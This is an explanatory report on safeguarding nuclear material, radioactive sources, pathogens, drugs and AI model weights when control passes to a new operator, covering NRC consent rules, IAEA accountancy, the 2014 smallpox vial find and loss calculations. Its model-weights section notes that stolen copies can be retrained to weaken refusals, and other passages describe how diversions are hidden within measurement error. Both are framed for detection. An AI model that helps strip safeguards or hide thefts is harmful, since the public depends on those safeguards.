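# Custody and continuity of dangerous materials, sensitive data and AI model weights when control passes to a new operator

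## What can go wrong when control of a dangerous asset changes

Nuclear material, radioactive sources, pathogens, explosives, sensitive data and AI model weights can all do serious harm if stolen or misused. The organisations that hold them count, seal and monitor them, and limit who can reach them. These measures depend on people to keep the records, answer alarms and cancel departed employees' passwords. When an organisation changes hands, goes bankrupt, loses a contract or is defeated in a war, those people may leave, go unpaid or no longer know whom they answer to, so protection can weaken while the asset remains just as dangerous.

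### Ownership, custody and control

Suppose a hospital treats cancer patients with a radiotherapy machine that contains a small, intensely radioactive piece of cobalt inside a shielded head. The hospital leases the machine from the company that owns it. Custody is physical or technical possession of an asset, with the duty to guard it. The hospital's radiotherapy staff have custody because they keep the machine behind a locked door and answer for its safety. Control is the authority to decide when and how an asset is used. The hospital's management has control because it decides who may use the machine, when it runs and when it goes back to the owner.

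Suppose a hospital leases a treatment machine, and a larger hospital group buys the hospital. The leasing company still owns the machine, and the same technician still unlocks the treatment room. Only control has changed, and nothing in the room looks different. Ownership, custody and control can also change in other combinations. If the leasing company sells its leases to a bank, only ownership changes. If the hospital's new management hires an outside firm to run the department, custody changes as well as control.

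A change of control is any event that moves control from one party (the outgoing operator) to another (the incoming operator), whether by sale, merger, restructuring, bankruptcy, contract or force. *Consolidated Guidance About Materials Licenses* (Beardsley, Chidakel and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines control in nearly the same words. It adds that a transfer of stock may or may not move control, a question that has its own legal test.

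Lawyers who draft a sale focus on ownership and payment. The leased machine belongs to somebody else, so it may not appear on the list of assets for sale, even though it is probably the most dangerous object in the building.

### Two ways of knowing that an asset is safe

The most developed methods come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses two kinds of evidence to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

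Material accountancy means keeping and checking a measured record of how much material there is, where it is and what has moved. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes how a plant operator divides the site into areas, records what each area holds, measures every transfer between them and periodically takes a physical inventory. The difference between the recorded amount and the measured amount is called the material unaccounted for. It is rarely zero in a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. The operator therefore has to judge whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain. For separate items, such as fuel assemblies or the hospital's single source, the operator mostly counts and identifies the items and checks that each is intact.

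A measurement describes an item only on the day it is taken, and repeating it takes time and money. Between measurements, operators and inspectors rely on containment and surveillance, which uses seals, cameras and sensors to show whether an item has been touched. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Inspectors have to examine the seal, how it is attached and the container itself, because someone could cut through the back of the box and leave the seal intact. The IAEA also uses seals to "freeze" unverified material until someone can measure it. This is useful in a handover because the new operator may arrive well before measuring instruments are available.

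Neither material counts nor seals and cameras are enough alone. If a drum was wrongly labelled before it was sealed, an intact seal will not reveal the error. A count can miss a good substitute. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion includes using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another facility for the length of an inspection. Seals and cameras can detect those movements, but the agency still treats accountancy as fundamental and containment and surveillance as its complement. A broken seal or a failed camera does not in itself mean that anything is missing, and inspectors settle the question by verifying the material.

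### Why a break in the record is hard to repair

Together, the two kinds of evidence give continuity of knowledge, an unbroken chain of evidence that an item is still there and still the same as when it was last verified. A monitoring gap is a period with no trustworthy evidence of what happened to the asset.

A camera that is switched back on records only from that moment forward, so it cannot show who entered the room while it was off, what they carried out or whether they left a substitute behind. Similarly, a new seal can only show that a container's contents have not changed since someone attached it. To restore confidence, the operator has to measure everything again and compare the results with the last trustworthy record. A good match shows that the material is still there, but it may not show whether someone ran the equipment in the meantime or built more of it elsewhere.

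The IAEA's monitoring of Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement shrank in February 2021. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, later warned that even if Iran resumed full cooperation, the agency would have to address what had happened while its equipment was off. In remarks published by Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, he expected considerable difficulty in matching Iran's declared centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and heavy water with the situation before the gap. In a statement to the agency's board, also carried by Crisis Group, he said any new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would carry some uncertainty, which would grow the longer the gap lasted.

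A larger break followed the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025, after which Iran stopped admitting inspectors to the affected sites. In a restricted IAEA document reported by The Business Times in November 2026 (*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*), Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Inspectors could not verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of it. Without that evidence, the agency could not rule out diversion, but this does not establish that any uranium was diverted.

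A gap of more than a year matters because it is many times longer than the IAEA's estimate of the time needed to turn highly enriched uranium into weapon components. Inspectors verified in 2021 that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, according to Georgia Tech's *What happens when a country seeks to develop a peaceful nuclear energy program?* If the whole stock is at that level, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. It estimates that turning pure compounds of such uranium into metal weapon components takes one to three weeks if the facilities are ready and tested.

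Iran held the material before and after monitoring failed, so its case is not a handover. The parties dispute who is to blame for the failure. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, attributed the loss of continuity to the attacks, as Mehr News Agency reported in *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He may be right, and the cause affects who should restore continuity, but it does not shorten the period without evidence.

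Sources differ on how complete such a loss is. Georgia Tech considers the chain gone once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras, and says later access may not reveal what happened in between. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014), a paper from Purdue University and the Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories, treats confidence as a matter of degree. It depends on the time since the last measurement, which attributes were being monitored, whether the data are authentic, what is known about possible system failures, and the number and type of data collected. The second view is more useful to someone taking over a site. A ten-minute power cut in a vault whose door seal held leaves less uncertainty than a year without inspectors, and treating both as total loss would make every handover fail.

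### The kinds of change and who is left to hand over

The incoming operator can fill many gaps in the records by asking people who were there at the time. The biggest difference between types of control change is whether those people remain.

| Kind of change | What moves | Who is still present to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or merger | Control, often ownership | Outgoing managers until closing; usually most site staff afterwards |
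| Internal restructuring | Control, between parts of one group | Nearly everyone, though they may not see it as a handover |
| Replacement of a contractor | Custody, sometimes control | The owner, and the old contractor until its contract ends |
| Bankruptcy | Control, often to a trustee or administrator | An official with legal powers but perhaps no technical knowledge; staff while their pay lasts |
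| Abandonment | Nobody takes over | Nobody, until a regulator or a passer-by finds the asset |
| Seizure | Custody and control, by force or legal order | Site staff, if they stay and can speak freely |
| Fall of a government | Control, and often the regulator's authority | Individual guards and technicians, possibly unpaid |
| Loss of the protecting staff | Neither ownership nor control | The owner, without the people who knew how the protection worked |

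The last row is easy to miss because it involves no change of control. The owner transfers no contract and files no application with a regulator, but it can still end up knowing as little about its own locks and alarms as a stranger would.

Internal restructuring deserves more scrutiny than its place in the table suggests. The people who know the asset still work there, so nobody may think to count it. But the legal entity that held the licence, employed the guards or paid for the alarm line may no longer exist.

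### Four failures that recur

Sometimes nobody is responsible for the asset. In the hospital example, the lessor assumes that the hospital is guarding the machine, the seller assumes that its duty ended at closing, and the buyer's list of assets does not include the machine. If the buyer then closes the department, the machine can become an orphan source, which is a radioactive source that no one controls because it was abandoned, lost, stolen or never regulated.

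In other cases the handover inventory is wrong. This is the count and measurement that closes the outgoing operator's account and opens the incoming operator's. An incoming operator who copies the old records also copies their errors, some of which may be deliberate. The IAEA lists overstated shipments and understated receipts among the ways to conceal a diversion, and notes that the concealment can begin before anyone removes the material. A shortage discovered a year after the sale then looks like the new operator's loss, and investigators may be unable to tell when it occurred. An intrusion or loss that began under the outgoing operator and passes unnoticed to the incoming one is called an inherited compromise. A count of the material in storage may also miss waste buried on the site. Beardsley and colleagues explain that if work continues at the site, the NRC will not authorise a change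 of control until the new licensee has received the waste disposal records, including those for on-site burials.

Monitoring can lapse for mundane reasons. The camera maintenance contract may be in the outgoing company's name, the data line may end at its head office, or the alarm may call someone who no longer works there. These lapses also come at a bad time, because unusual movements attract less attention when there are removal vans at the gate and unfamiliar contractors in the corridors.

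People who had access before the handover also tend to keep it. Former employees still have keys and remember door codes, and a supplier's remote login keeps working because nobody at the new company knows it exists. The new operator can change the locks on a physical store and count what is inside, but cutting off access to data does not remove copies a former employee may already have made.

### Model weights, and the difference between removing and copying

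Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A developer produces them through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers using very large amounts of data until the model's output is good enough. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while copying the finished files costs almost nothing by comparison. The developer cannot monitor someone who runs a copy on their own machines, and that person can use further training to weaken the model's refusals. As in the hospital, different organizations can hold the three roles. One company in a group may own the weights while another decides how to use them, and a cloud provider may have custody of the servers that store them.

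Stealing nuclear material leaves a shortfall. The thief may hide it for a time with a dummy or a false entry, but a sufficiently careful measurement can reveal it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the number of files, their sizes and their cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from each file's contents) stay the same. Pathogens fall somewhere in between, since a thief can take a tiny sample from a vial and grow more of it elsewhere without changing the number of vials.

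Accountancy is still useful for data, and in one respect it works better than it does for nuclear material. A hash can confirm that a file is identical to the recorded one, without the measurement error that arises when a plant handles nuclear material as powder. It can also reveal a corrupted or substituted file, but it cannot detect theft by copying. Evidence of copying has to come from containment and surveillance, which for data means access controls, logs and records of network traffic.

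A monitoring gap does more lasting damage with model weights than with uranium. Inspectors who return to a uranium store after a year can, in principle, measure the stock and confirm that none is missing. A new operator who inherits logs with a one-week gap can verify every copy on the weight manifest, the signed list of known copies, but cannot tell from that check whether someone made an unlisted copy during that week.

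## Deciding whether control has changed and obtaining consent

The first step in a handover is to decide whether control is changing, because that determines whether a regulator has to agree beforehand. The NRC's rules are the most useful example because the agency licenses many kinds of radioactive material, from portable gauges to uranium fuel plants, and has published its test for control, summaries of past cases and a list of what the parties must tell it. Many US states license smaller quantities under agreements with the NRC. The Oklahoma Department of Environmental Quality uses the same test and also requires written consent in advance, according to its *Information Needed for Transfer of Control*.

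### Who can decide how the licence is used

US regulation 10 CFR 30.34(b) prohibits the transfer of a licence for radioactive material until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has received full information and consented in writing. The ban covers transfers made "either voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly", so it applies to forced sales as well as agreed ones, and to the sale of a parent company whose own staff never handle the material. A licensee that files for bankruptcy must also notify the NRC.

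The NRC looks for whoever has the authority to decide when and how the licence is used. An NRC appeal board ruled in 1990 that, in a company, this means the people who can set corporate policy, either as owners or because the owners have delegated that power to them. Whether a share sale transfers that power depends on how much say the buyer gains. A fund that buys 5 per cent of a hospital company cannot tell the radiotherapy department what to do, but a buyer with 70 per cent can replace the board and, through it, the head of the department. Beardsley and colleagues warn that a stake of less than half may also give the buyer control, presumably when it is large enough to outvote everyone else.

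The 1990 ruling concerned Safety Light Corporation, whose parent had sold all its shares in the company to the company's president and vice presidents. The same people ran the business before and after the sale, but the board held that control had moved because the parent's management had given up its right to overrule them. This could matter a great deal at a contaminated site if the parent had the money to clean it up and the managers did not.

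Hiring a contractor can bring new people on site without changing who has control. In one case that Beardsley and colleagues describe, a licensee hired a firm to oversee a plant. The licensee kept authority over the budget, policies and procedures, approved the contractor's managers and could remove them, and employed all the control-room operators itself. It could also end the contract without giving a reason. NRC staff agreed that this arrangement needed no consent. In another case, the licensee handed a second company responsibility for maintenance, radiation safety, procedures and records, and that company's president would receive the audit reports. The NRC treated this as a change of control and approved the second company as a joint holder of the licence.

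An agreement can transfer control even if it says that it does not. To avoid a change of control, one parent company that sold nearly all the assets of a licensed subsidiary signed an agreement with the buyer that the subsidiary would keep full control of its radioactive material. However, the buyer's board had the final say over the subsidiary's operations and executives, and the buyer had agreed to maintain the funds for cleaning up the site. The NRC found that control had passed to the buyer. Anyone reviewing a deal should therefore read the clauses on budgets, appointments and dismissals before the clause that states who is in control.

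Some internal restructurings do not require consent. The NRC required none when four licensees with the same parent changed their corporate form. The staff, facilities, equipment and procedures stayed the same, and each licensee, in its new form, accepted full liability for its site. The result would have been less certain if the restructuring had moved the security budget to another part of the group.

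The test can also miss changes that matter for security. One licensee sold a division that did no licensed work, and the buyer took ownership of the building where the licensee kept using its radioactive material. The two companies shared the building and wanted the buyer's employees to do licensed work under the licensee's supervision until the buyer had its own licence. The NRC found no change of control because the licensee still decided how to use the material. A licensee in that position still needs a new access list and new locks, even though it does not need consent.

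The NRC decides in every case whether control has changed, so licensees have to report suspected changes as well as definite ones. In 1995 a licensing board read the law as covering actions that transfer even potential control. On that reading, a buyer could breach the law by acquiring the power to direct a site, even if it never gives an order.

### The six things an applicant must supply

The outgoing operator is mainly responsible for applying for consent, but the incoming operator usually has to supply some of the information. Beardsley and colleagues divide the application into six subjects. The last column gives the failure each subject is best suited to prevent.

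| Subject | What the NRC needs to know | Failure it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | What is being sold, who owns whom before and after, and whether the incoming operator has the skills and money to run the site | The parties present a sale as a change of name, or the buyer cannot afford to protect the material |
| Personnel | Who will have authority over the material, who will be responsible for radiation safety, and their training and experience | The only qualified person leaves on the day of the sale |
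| Location, equipment and procedures | Any new or discontinued site, and changes to storage, equipment or emergency plans | Staff move material to an unsuitable room, or emergency calls still go to the seller |
| Surveillance records | Whether routine checks are up to date and will be on the day of transfer | The seller stops checking, and nobody can later tell when a leak or loss began |
| Decommissioning records | Contamination, radiation levels, past waste disposal and who will pay for the clean-up | The buyer finds contamination that neither company will pay to remove |
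| Existing commitments | Whether the incoming operator will keep the seller's promises to the NRC or run its own programme | A repair promised to an inspector is forgotten when the company changes hands |

The NRC asks for organisation charts from before and after the sale, including any parent companies. Comparing them is a quick way to spot a holding company added by the sale. Buyers of fuel plants must also show that they can pay for normal operations, for example with past income statements and forecast balance sheets.

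The personnel section covers the radiation safety officer, who runs the licensee's protection programme and must have the authority to stop unsafe work. It also covers the reviewing official, who decides which employees may be alone with the most dangerous sources. A buyer looking for savings might merge these posts with similar ones at its head office, leaving nobody on site who knows the material. The section is mainly about people who gain responsibility, so the incoming operator should add a list of everyone who is losing it, which it will need to collect keys and close accounts.

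In these rules, "surveillance" means routine checks such as leak tests, physical inventories and ventilation measurements, not camera monitoring. The sale does not suspend any of these checks. The licensee must explain why any check is overdue and how it will correct the problem. A contractor or the buyer may do the work if the licence allows it and both parties agree. This helps when the seller's technicians are already looking for other jobs, but someone still has to name who will do each test in the final weeks.

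The parties also have to report what contamination is present, how they measured it and how sensitive the method was, because the buyer cannot rule out a contaminant that the instrument could not have detected. If work continues during the transfer, the parties can agree to survey the site or the buyer can accept it "as is". Accepting it saves time, but a survey gives both companies a dated record to use if they later disagree about who caused the contamination. The buyer must agree in writing to take responsibility for decommissioning. If the licensee has to set aside money or provide a financial guarantee for the clean-up, the parties confirm that it will be in the buyer's name before the licence is transferred.

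### Keeping the old programme or proposing a new one

The incoming operator can agree to follow every condition and promise attached to the existing licence, or it can describe its own programme. Adopting the existing programme is usually the safer way to start, because staff continue with procedures they know and the regulator has less new material to review during the transfer.

The old programme may not work without the seller. Suppose the seller had promised that a specialist from its head office would inspect the source vault every month. After the sale, that specialist doesn't work for the buyer. The buyer could also easily overlook the promise, because it may be in a letter sent years earlier to support a licence amendment and not in the licence itself. Before adopting the programme, the buyer should go through these documents and name a person, a budget and any outside service for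 each commitment. If a commitment depends on the seller, the buyer needs a replacement or a temporary service contract. The buyer can propose a new programme later, but the old conditions apply until the NRC issues an amendment.

Open inspection findings, which are problems an inspector has recorded and the licensee has not yet resolved, need the same attention. The buyer can accept full responsibility for them and for any enforcement action that follows, or it can propose another way to meet the requirements. The seller can also promise to resolve them with the NRC before the transfer. This last option suits problems whose resolution depends on the seller's memory or records, such as an unexplained difference in an old inventory, more than problems the buyer could fix just as well, such as a broken alarm.

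### The timetable and the public comment period

According to the NRC's *Regulatory Requirements for Transfer of Control (Change of Ownership)* (Regulatory Issue Summary 2014-08, 2016), the parties should submit full information at least 90 days before the planned transfer for most sites, and at least six months before it for complex sites. Complex sites include uranium recovery facilities and may include sites with contaminated groundwater or foreign owners.

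The agency posts each application on its website and allows 30 days for written comments. It normally waits until that period ends before giving consent, but it can act sooner in extenuating circumstances to protect public health and safety. The licensee may answer a comment within 10 days. People who want a formal hearing must request one within 60 days of the posting and show that they have standing (a sufficient interest in the case).

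Comments do not become part of the formal record for the decision, so they have limited legal weight, but their practical value may be greater. For example, a former employee might remember a spill that is missing from the records, and the NRC could ask both companies about it while the seller still has the staff to investigate.

The NRC can approve a sale to a foreign owner only if it finds that the transfer would not harm national defence and security, and it looks at whether the owner could direct the licensed work. Beardsley and colleagues describe a licensee that became wholly owned by a foreign company. NRC staff accepted the change after the licensee committed to keeping its headquarters, management, key personnel and licensed activities unchanged. In other cases the parties may have to exclude certain directors from decisions about classified information or nuclear material.

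### Notice, consent or a new registration

Rules on changes of control vary in strictness. The lightest let the operator go ahead once it has notified the regulator. Under a consent rule, the operator has to wait for the regulator's answer. Under the strictest rules, the old permission does not pass to the buyer, so the buyer has to qualify for its own.

US rules for controlled drugs combine advance notice with a new registration. Under 21 CFR 1301.52, a pharmacy that sells its business must notify the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) at least 14 days before it transfers its drugs. The transfer can proceed unless the DEA objects before the planned date, and the parties count the drugs on the day of transfer. The seller cannot pass on its registration without the DEA's written consent, so the buyer normally needs its own. The rule applies when the registered business closes or hands over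 its activities. On its face, it does not cover the sale of shares in a pharmacy company that keeps trading as before, which is the kind of change the NRC's test is designed to detect.

The rules for select agents are closer to the NRC's. Select agents are listed pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and ricin, that could seriously threaten public health. Under 42 CFR 73.7, a laboratory must apply to amend its registration before its ownership or control changes. The individuals who own or control the laboratory must also pass a security risk assessment by the FBI, though public universities and government laboratories are exempt from this requirement. The rule is mainly about who the new owners are, while much of the NRC's application is about the condition of the site.

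The NRC has broadened its own view of what counts as a change of control. In 1981 it told a lawyer that the sale of a parent company needed no approval if the licensee kept its name and its operating staff did not change substantially. In a later case described by Beardsley and colleagues, a holding company bought 70 per cent of a licensee's parent and assured the NRC that the licensee's name, management and staff would remain the same. The NRC still found a change of control, because the new owner could now decide how to use the licence. The later approach is better for security, because a new owner can halve the number of guards without replacing the people who handle the material.

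The NRC has also changed its mind about what the buyer should receive. At one stage it stopped issuing new licences after changes of ownership and amended the existing ones instead. In *Unauthorized Transfer of Ownership or Control of Licensed Activities* (1994), the NRC explained that a company could not sell just its licence. If someone bought the whole company and nothing else changed, a letter stating that the NRC had no objection could be enough. The NRC (2001) later announced guidance that replaced all the earlier documents. In the current edition, Beardsley and colleagues recommend ending the old licence and reviewing a new application when ownership changes, even if everything on the licence remains the same. If the licensee sells part of its operation to a company that already has a licence, they recommend amending both licences.

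Notice alone is quick and cheap. It suits small changes, such as a new company name, but the regulator has to deal with an unqualified buyer after the sale. Consent lets the regulator refuse or set conditions while the outgoing operator still has its staff and its legal duties. A new registration prevents the buyer from relying on approvals given to someone else. It works well for a pharmacy, where two people can count the stock in a day and the seller's duties are mostly finished once the drugs have gone.

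Some duties at a contaminated site last for decades, and an unfinished repair or a promise to monitor groundwater can be lost when a new licence replaces the old one. A regulator that chooses a new registration for such a site should attach the old commitments to it and keep the old licence in force until the new one starts. For most dangerous assets that stay in place after a sale, prior consent is the better choice because it deals with the same problems without requiring a new set of documents on the day control changes.

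### Sales that went ahead without consent

The NRC ranks violations from Severity Level I, the most serious, to Level IV. It typically treats a transfer without consent as Level III and may fine or issue orders to either party. The NRC warned in 1994 that it may refer wilful failures to obtain consent to the Justice Department for possible criminal prosecution.

Some companies have told the NRC about a change of control only after it took effect. In one of two cases released by the NRC (2024), the sale of all of a licensee's shares took effect on 1 January 1996, and the licensee informed the agency in a letter dated 8 March. In the other, a transfer took effect on 3 January 1996, and the NRC learned of it from letters dated September and October 1997, more than 20 months later. During that time, an inspector with a question about the material might have contacted people who no longer had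 authority over it. The NRC issued a notice of violation in both cases, which is a formal citation that does not itself impose a fine.

Bass Energy, a company in West Virginia, received a larger penalty. According to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees*, it had twice transferred control of radioactive material to unlicensed companies without consent, failed to secure or watch the material, and given the agency incomplete or inaccurate information. The NRC classed the case as Level II, proposed a fine of $8,800 on 30 June 2000 and ordered payment on 29 September. The fine covered all these failures, not just the missing consent.

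Beardsley and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a licensee received a Level IV notice after merging into another company without prior consent. The licensee reported no change in its radiation safety staff. These penalties are small beside the price of most companies, and a buyer in a hurry might regard them as a cost of closing on time. The risk of prosecution or of orders against both parties is probably a stronger deterrent.

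### The objection about delay and confidentiality

Requiring prior consent can delay a sale for months. During that time, the seller may run out of money, lenders may withdraw, and important staff may leave once they hear that the site is for sale. The delay can therefore weaken the protection the rule is meant to preserve. Publishing the application adds to the problem because competitors, customers and employees can learn about a deal the parties would rather keep private.

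The NRC replies that it does not intend to interfere with business decisions. It asks only for the business information it needs to decide whether control will change, and its review is about safety, security and the environment. It also encourages early notice of a planned change. In a letter to reactor operators, who are subject to a similar consent rule, the NRC explained that this helps it assign staff and avoid unnecessary delay.

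The NRC accepts that publicity can harm the licensee and others involved in the deal. Under 10 CFR 2.390, they can ask it to withhold trade secrets and commercial or financial information. If the NRC refuses, the applicant can withdraw the information; otherwise, the NRC will disregard any claim that it is proprietary. The NRC also withholds certain details about the quantity, location and security of radioactive material. Applicants have to mark pages containing such information correctly, since the rest of the application becomes public.

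This keeps the deal's price confidential more reliably than it does the deal's existence. The parties can manage most of that problem by signing the contract, announcing it and making NRC consent a condition of closing. The contract should then say who pays for guards, tests and key staff until closing, and it should leave authority over the site with the seller. A buyer that starts approving the site's budget or dismissing its managers before the NRC consents may already have taken control.

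## Taking the inventory at the handover

Once the regulator has agreed to the transfer, the two operators have to take a handover inventory to establish what is actually on the site. This is often the last chance to ask the outgoing staff about a missing drum or an illegible label before they leave.

### One count for two accounts

Under the US rule on controlled drugs, 21 CFR 1301.52, as published by FindLaw, a pharmacy takes a complete inventory on the day of transfer. This serves as both the seller's final inventory and the buyer's first, and each keeps a copy.

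The seller's records for those drugs go to the buyer on the same day. The seller remains responsible for their accuracy up to that date, and the buyer becomes responsible for keeping them. If the business must file regular reports, the seller marks its last one "Final". The buyer's first report starts the day after the transfer and lists the transferred drugs as receipts, so there is no gap or overlap between the two reports.

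The IAEA likewise uses the physical inventory of nuclear material that ends one accounting period to begin the next. If the seller counted on Friday and the buyer on Monday, their honest lists could disagree, and neither would have to account for what changed over the weekend.

A shared count can also be wrong. Suppose the seller's clerk writes down 100 bottles, the buyer's clerk signs without checking, and the shelf holds 98. The seller's account closes with no shortage, and the buyer starts with two bottles fewer than its records show. The transfer rule does not itself require the parties to compare the count with the seller's earlier records, but they should do so before either signs.

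They also need to settle who will own each item. Today's Veterinary Business warns that controlled drugs belong to the registered person who ordered them, so the buyer of a veterinary practice does not acquire them automatically. The seller has to take them to a newly registered location, transfer them to another registrant or have them destroyed.

### How to take a joint inventory

The parties first stop all movements and agree on a cut-off time. The DEA's general inventory rule in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations) allows a business to count at opening or closing time but requires it to record which. Without that record, a delivery at noon could end up in both accounts or in neither. The parties should write down the last receipt and the last shipment before the cut-off and list anything in transit.

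Some plants cannot empty their pipes and vessels for a count, so the operator has to estimate what is inside. For plants that keep a near-continuous account, the IAEA requires the operator to document the method and state the uncertainty for each estimate.

Next, the team lists every item on the site. It checks the outgoing operator's records against the shelves to find missing items. It also has to start from the shelves, and look in rooms that are supposed to be empty, to find items that aren't in the records. The DEA rule requires businesses to include in their inventory any drugs they keep at unregistered locations.

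The team should not rely on labels alone. US House committee staff described one example in a memorandum published with the investigation report of the CDC (2014), the US public health agency. In about 2002 or 2003, a laboratory at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) used labels to register sealed envelopes of dangerous bacteria that nobody had opened since 1960. The NIH moved the envelopes after a flood in 2007 and registered them again without opening them. When staff opened them in 2008, one envelope held seven more vials of *Burkholderia* bacteria than the records listed.

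For each item, the team compares the serial number, container and seal with the list. If the seal is intact and has a trustworthy history, the team may not need to measure the contents again. The incoming operator then chooses a random sample of the other containers to measure. It should do this only after both parties have agreed on the list and stopped all movements, so that nobody can refill a container they expect the team to open.

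The parties then reconcile the results with the books. They start from the last physical inventory and add or subtract every later movement, using original documents such as delivery notes and weighing slips. The IAEA distinguishes between a correction, which fixes a mistake or records a better measurement, and an adjustment, which records a difference that remains. Each correction has to identify the entry it changes. If the outgoing operator overwrites the old figure to match the new inventory, nobody can later see the difference.

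Finally, both parties sign the item list, the measurements and a list of unresolved differences. They can agree on what was there that day even if they don't agree on why something is missing.

### The smallpox vials that nobody listed

On 1 July 1972, the US government transferred the NIH's Division of Biological Standards to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. The division became the FDA's Bureau of Biologics but stayed in Building 29A on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The NIH told the House committee that it had no record of any smallpox or other pathogen samples being transferred.

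Exactly 42 years later, an FDA scientist was clearing out a shared cold room in the building before a move to another campus. He opened one of 12 cardboard boxes on a corner shelf and found a vial labelled "variola", the virus that causes smallpox. The boxes held 327 glass vials dated from 1946 to 1964. Six contained genetic material from the smallpox virus, and the CDC confirmed that the virus in at least two was viable. The World Health Organization (WHO) had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one at the CDC and one in Russia, were supposed to hold the virus.

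The scientist had seen the boxes when he started using the room in 1992 and worked there every day, but he had never opened them. Investigators from the CDC and the FBI found no inventory and no record of who had entered the room. The staff they interviewed could not remember anyone locking it. The markings on the boxes skipped two numbers in a series, so at least two more boxes may once have existed. Without an earlier list, the investigators could not tell whether those boxes had been lost, destroyed or never filled.

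Both agencies had several opportunities to find the vials. FDA (2016) and the House staff describe the main ones.

| Year | Opportunity | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | The division moved from the NIH to the FDA | The NIH had no record of pathogen samples changing hands |
| 1980 | WHO declared smallpox eradicated, and laboratories were to give up their stocks | The FDA did not take a complete inventory of its laboratories |
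| 2002–2003 | A new US law required laboratories to declare dangerous pathogens, including the smallpox virus | Neither agency declared these vials |
| 2011 | Safety inspectors found cardboard in the cold room | They were concerned about mould, and the next year's inspection recorded no cardboard |
| 2012 | The NIH found unregistered anthrax on the campus, some of it in Building 29A | It searched only for anthrax, and scientists vouched only for their own materials |

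The House staff concluded that those who ran the earlier searches had assumed every dangerous sample belonged to a current researcher. One FDA scientist in the building told them he had checked only his own materials. The boxes had no known owner, so no one was responsible for checking them. When the NIH finally searched its laboratories room by room in 2014, it also found improperly stored plague, ricin and botulinum.

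The NIH appointed an outside panel, chaired by Kenneth Bernard, to review the incident. *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel* states that neither the panel nor the earlier investigations could find out who had owned the vials or how they had reached the cold room. The panel found no sign of malicious intent and no harm to anyone. It recommended assigning all research materials, including those in shared rooms, to named people and setting out responsibilities for shared space in written agreements. The FDA now requires departing scientists to transfer or destroy their hazardous samples.

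The discovery also showed why an inventory team needs a plan for unexpected finds. Five hours passed before anyone told the NIH official responsible for dangerous pathogens. An FDA manager then carried the vials to another building in a cardboard box and heard them clinking. Investigators later found one of them broken, though its label suggested the contents were harmless. Before opening the first box, the team should know who to call, how to pack a dangerous item and where to lock it up.

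Once the agencies had a list, they could account for everything on it. The FDA records that laboratories destroyed 211 of the 327 vials, including all six smallpox vials, and kept the other 116 for research.

### Calculating what is missing

When a plant handles powder, liquid or gas, the parties cannot simply count containers. They have to compare measured quantities using the material balance:

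**MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory. Suppose a uranium plant had 500 kg at its last physical inventory and has since received 120 kg and shipped 100 kg. Its book inventory is 500 + 120 − 100 = 520 kg. If the joint inventory finds 517 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

Whether 3 kg is a lot depends on the measurement error in the balance, which combines the errors in all four quantities. Suppose the standard deviation, which describes the typical size of an error, is 0.8 kg for the opening stock, 0.8 kg for the closing stock, and 0.3 kg each for receipts and shipments. If the errors are independent, the parties square the four standard deviations, add the squares to get 1.46, and take the square root. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 kg for the balance.

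The missing 3 kg is therefore 2.5 standard deviations. If nothing were missing and the errors followed a normal distribution, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about 1.2 per cent of balances. The IAEA typically uses limits of two or three standard deviations, which here are 2.4 kg and 3.6 kg, so the result exceeds the first limit but not the second. The parties should choose the limit before they see the result, because afterwards the seller will prefer the wider one.

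A result of 2.5 standard deviations is a good reason to investigate, but it does not mean there is a 98.8 per cent chance of theft. The uranium might be stuck in a filter, a clerk might have forgotten to record a shipment, or a scale might be wrong. The calculation also does not show when the loss occurred. If the last physical inventory was a year ago, the uranium could have disappeared at any time since then.

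A small difference does not prove that everything is there either. If someone stole 1 kg from this plant, the difference would exceed the 2.4 kg limit only about one time in eight. The IAEA calls hiding a theft within measurement error "diversion into MUF".

The error is much larger for some materials than for others. The IAEA's reference values for closing a balance are 0.3 per cent for uranium fuel fabrication, 4 per cent for scrap stores and 25 per cent for waste stores. For 500 kg, these would be 1.5 kg, 20 kg and 125 kg. A thief could therefore hide stolen uranium by recording it as waste, so the incoming operator should check any large transfers to waste made shortly before the sale.

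Changing instruments at the handover can create a false loss. Suppose the seller's scale reads 0.5 per cent too high and the buyer's scale is accurate. The seller would have recorded 500 kg of uranium as 502.5 kg, so 2.5 kg would appear to be missing when the buyer weighed it. Weighing everything again on the same scale would not reveal the problem. The parties should weigh certified reference weights and some of the containers on both scales before they start the inventory.

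For separate items that stay intact, the difference between the books and the count should be zero. If the books list 200 sealed cans and the team finds 199, measurement error cannot explain the missing can.

### Differences between shipper and receiver

When a handover moves the material to the buyer's site, the shipper and the receiver each measure every shipment. The gap between their measurements is called the shipper–receiver difference. In the IAEA's example, the shipper records 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, a difference of 5 kg.

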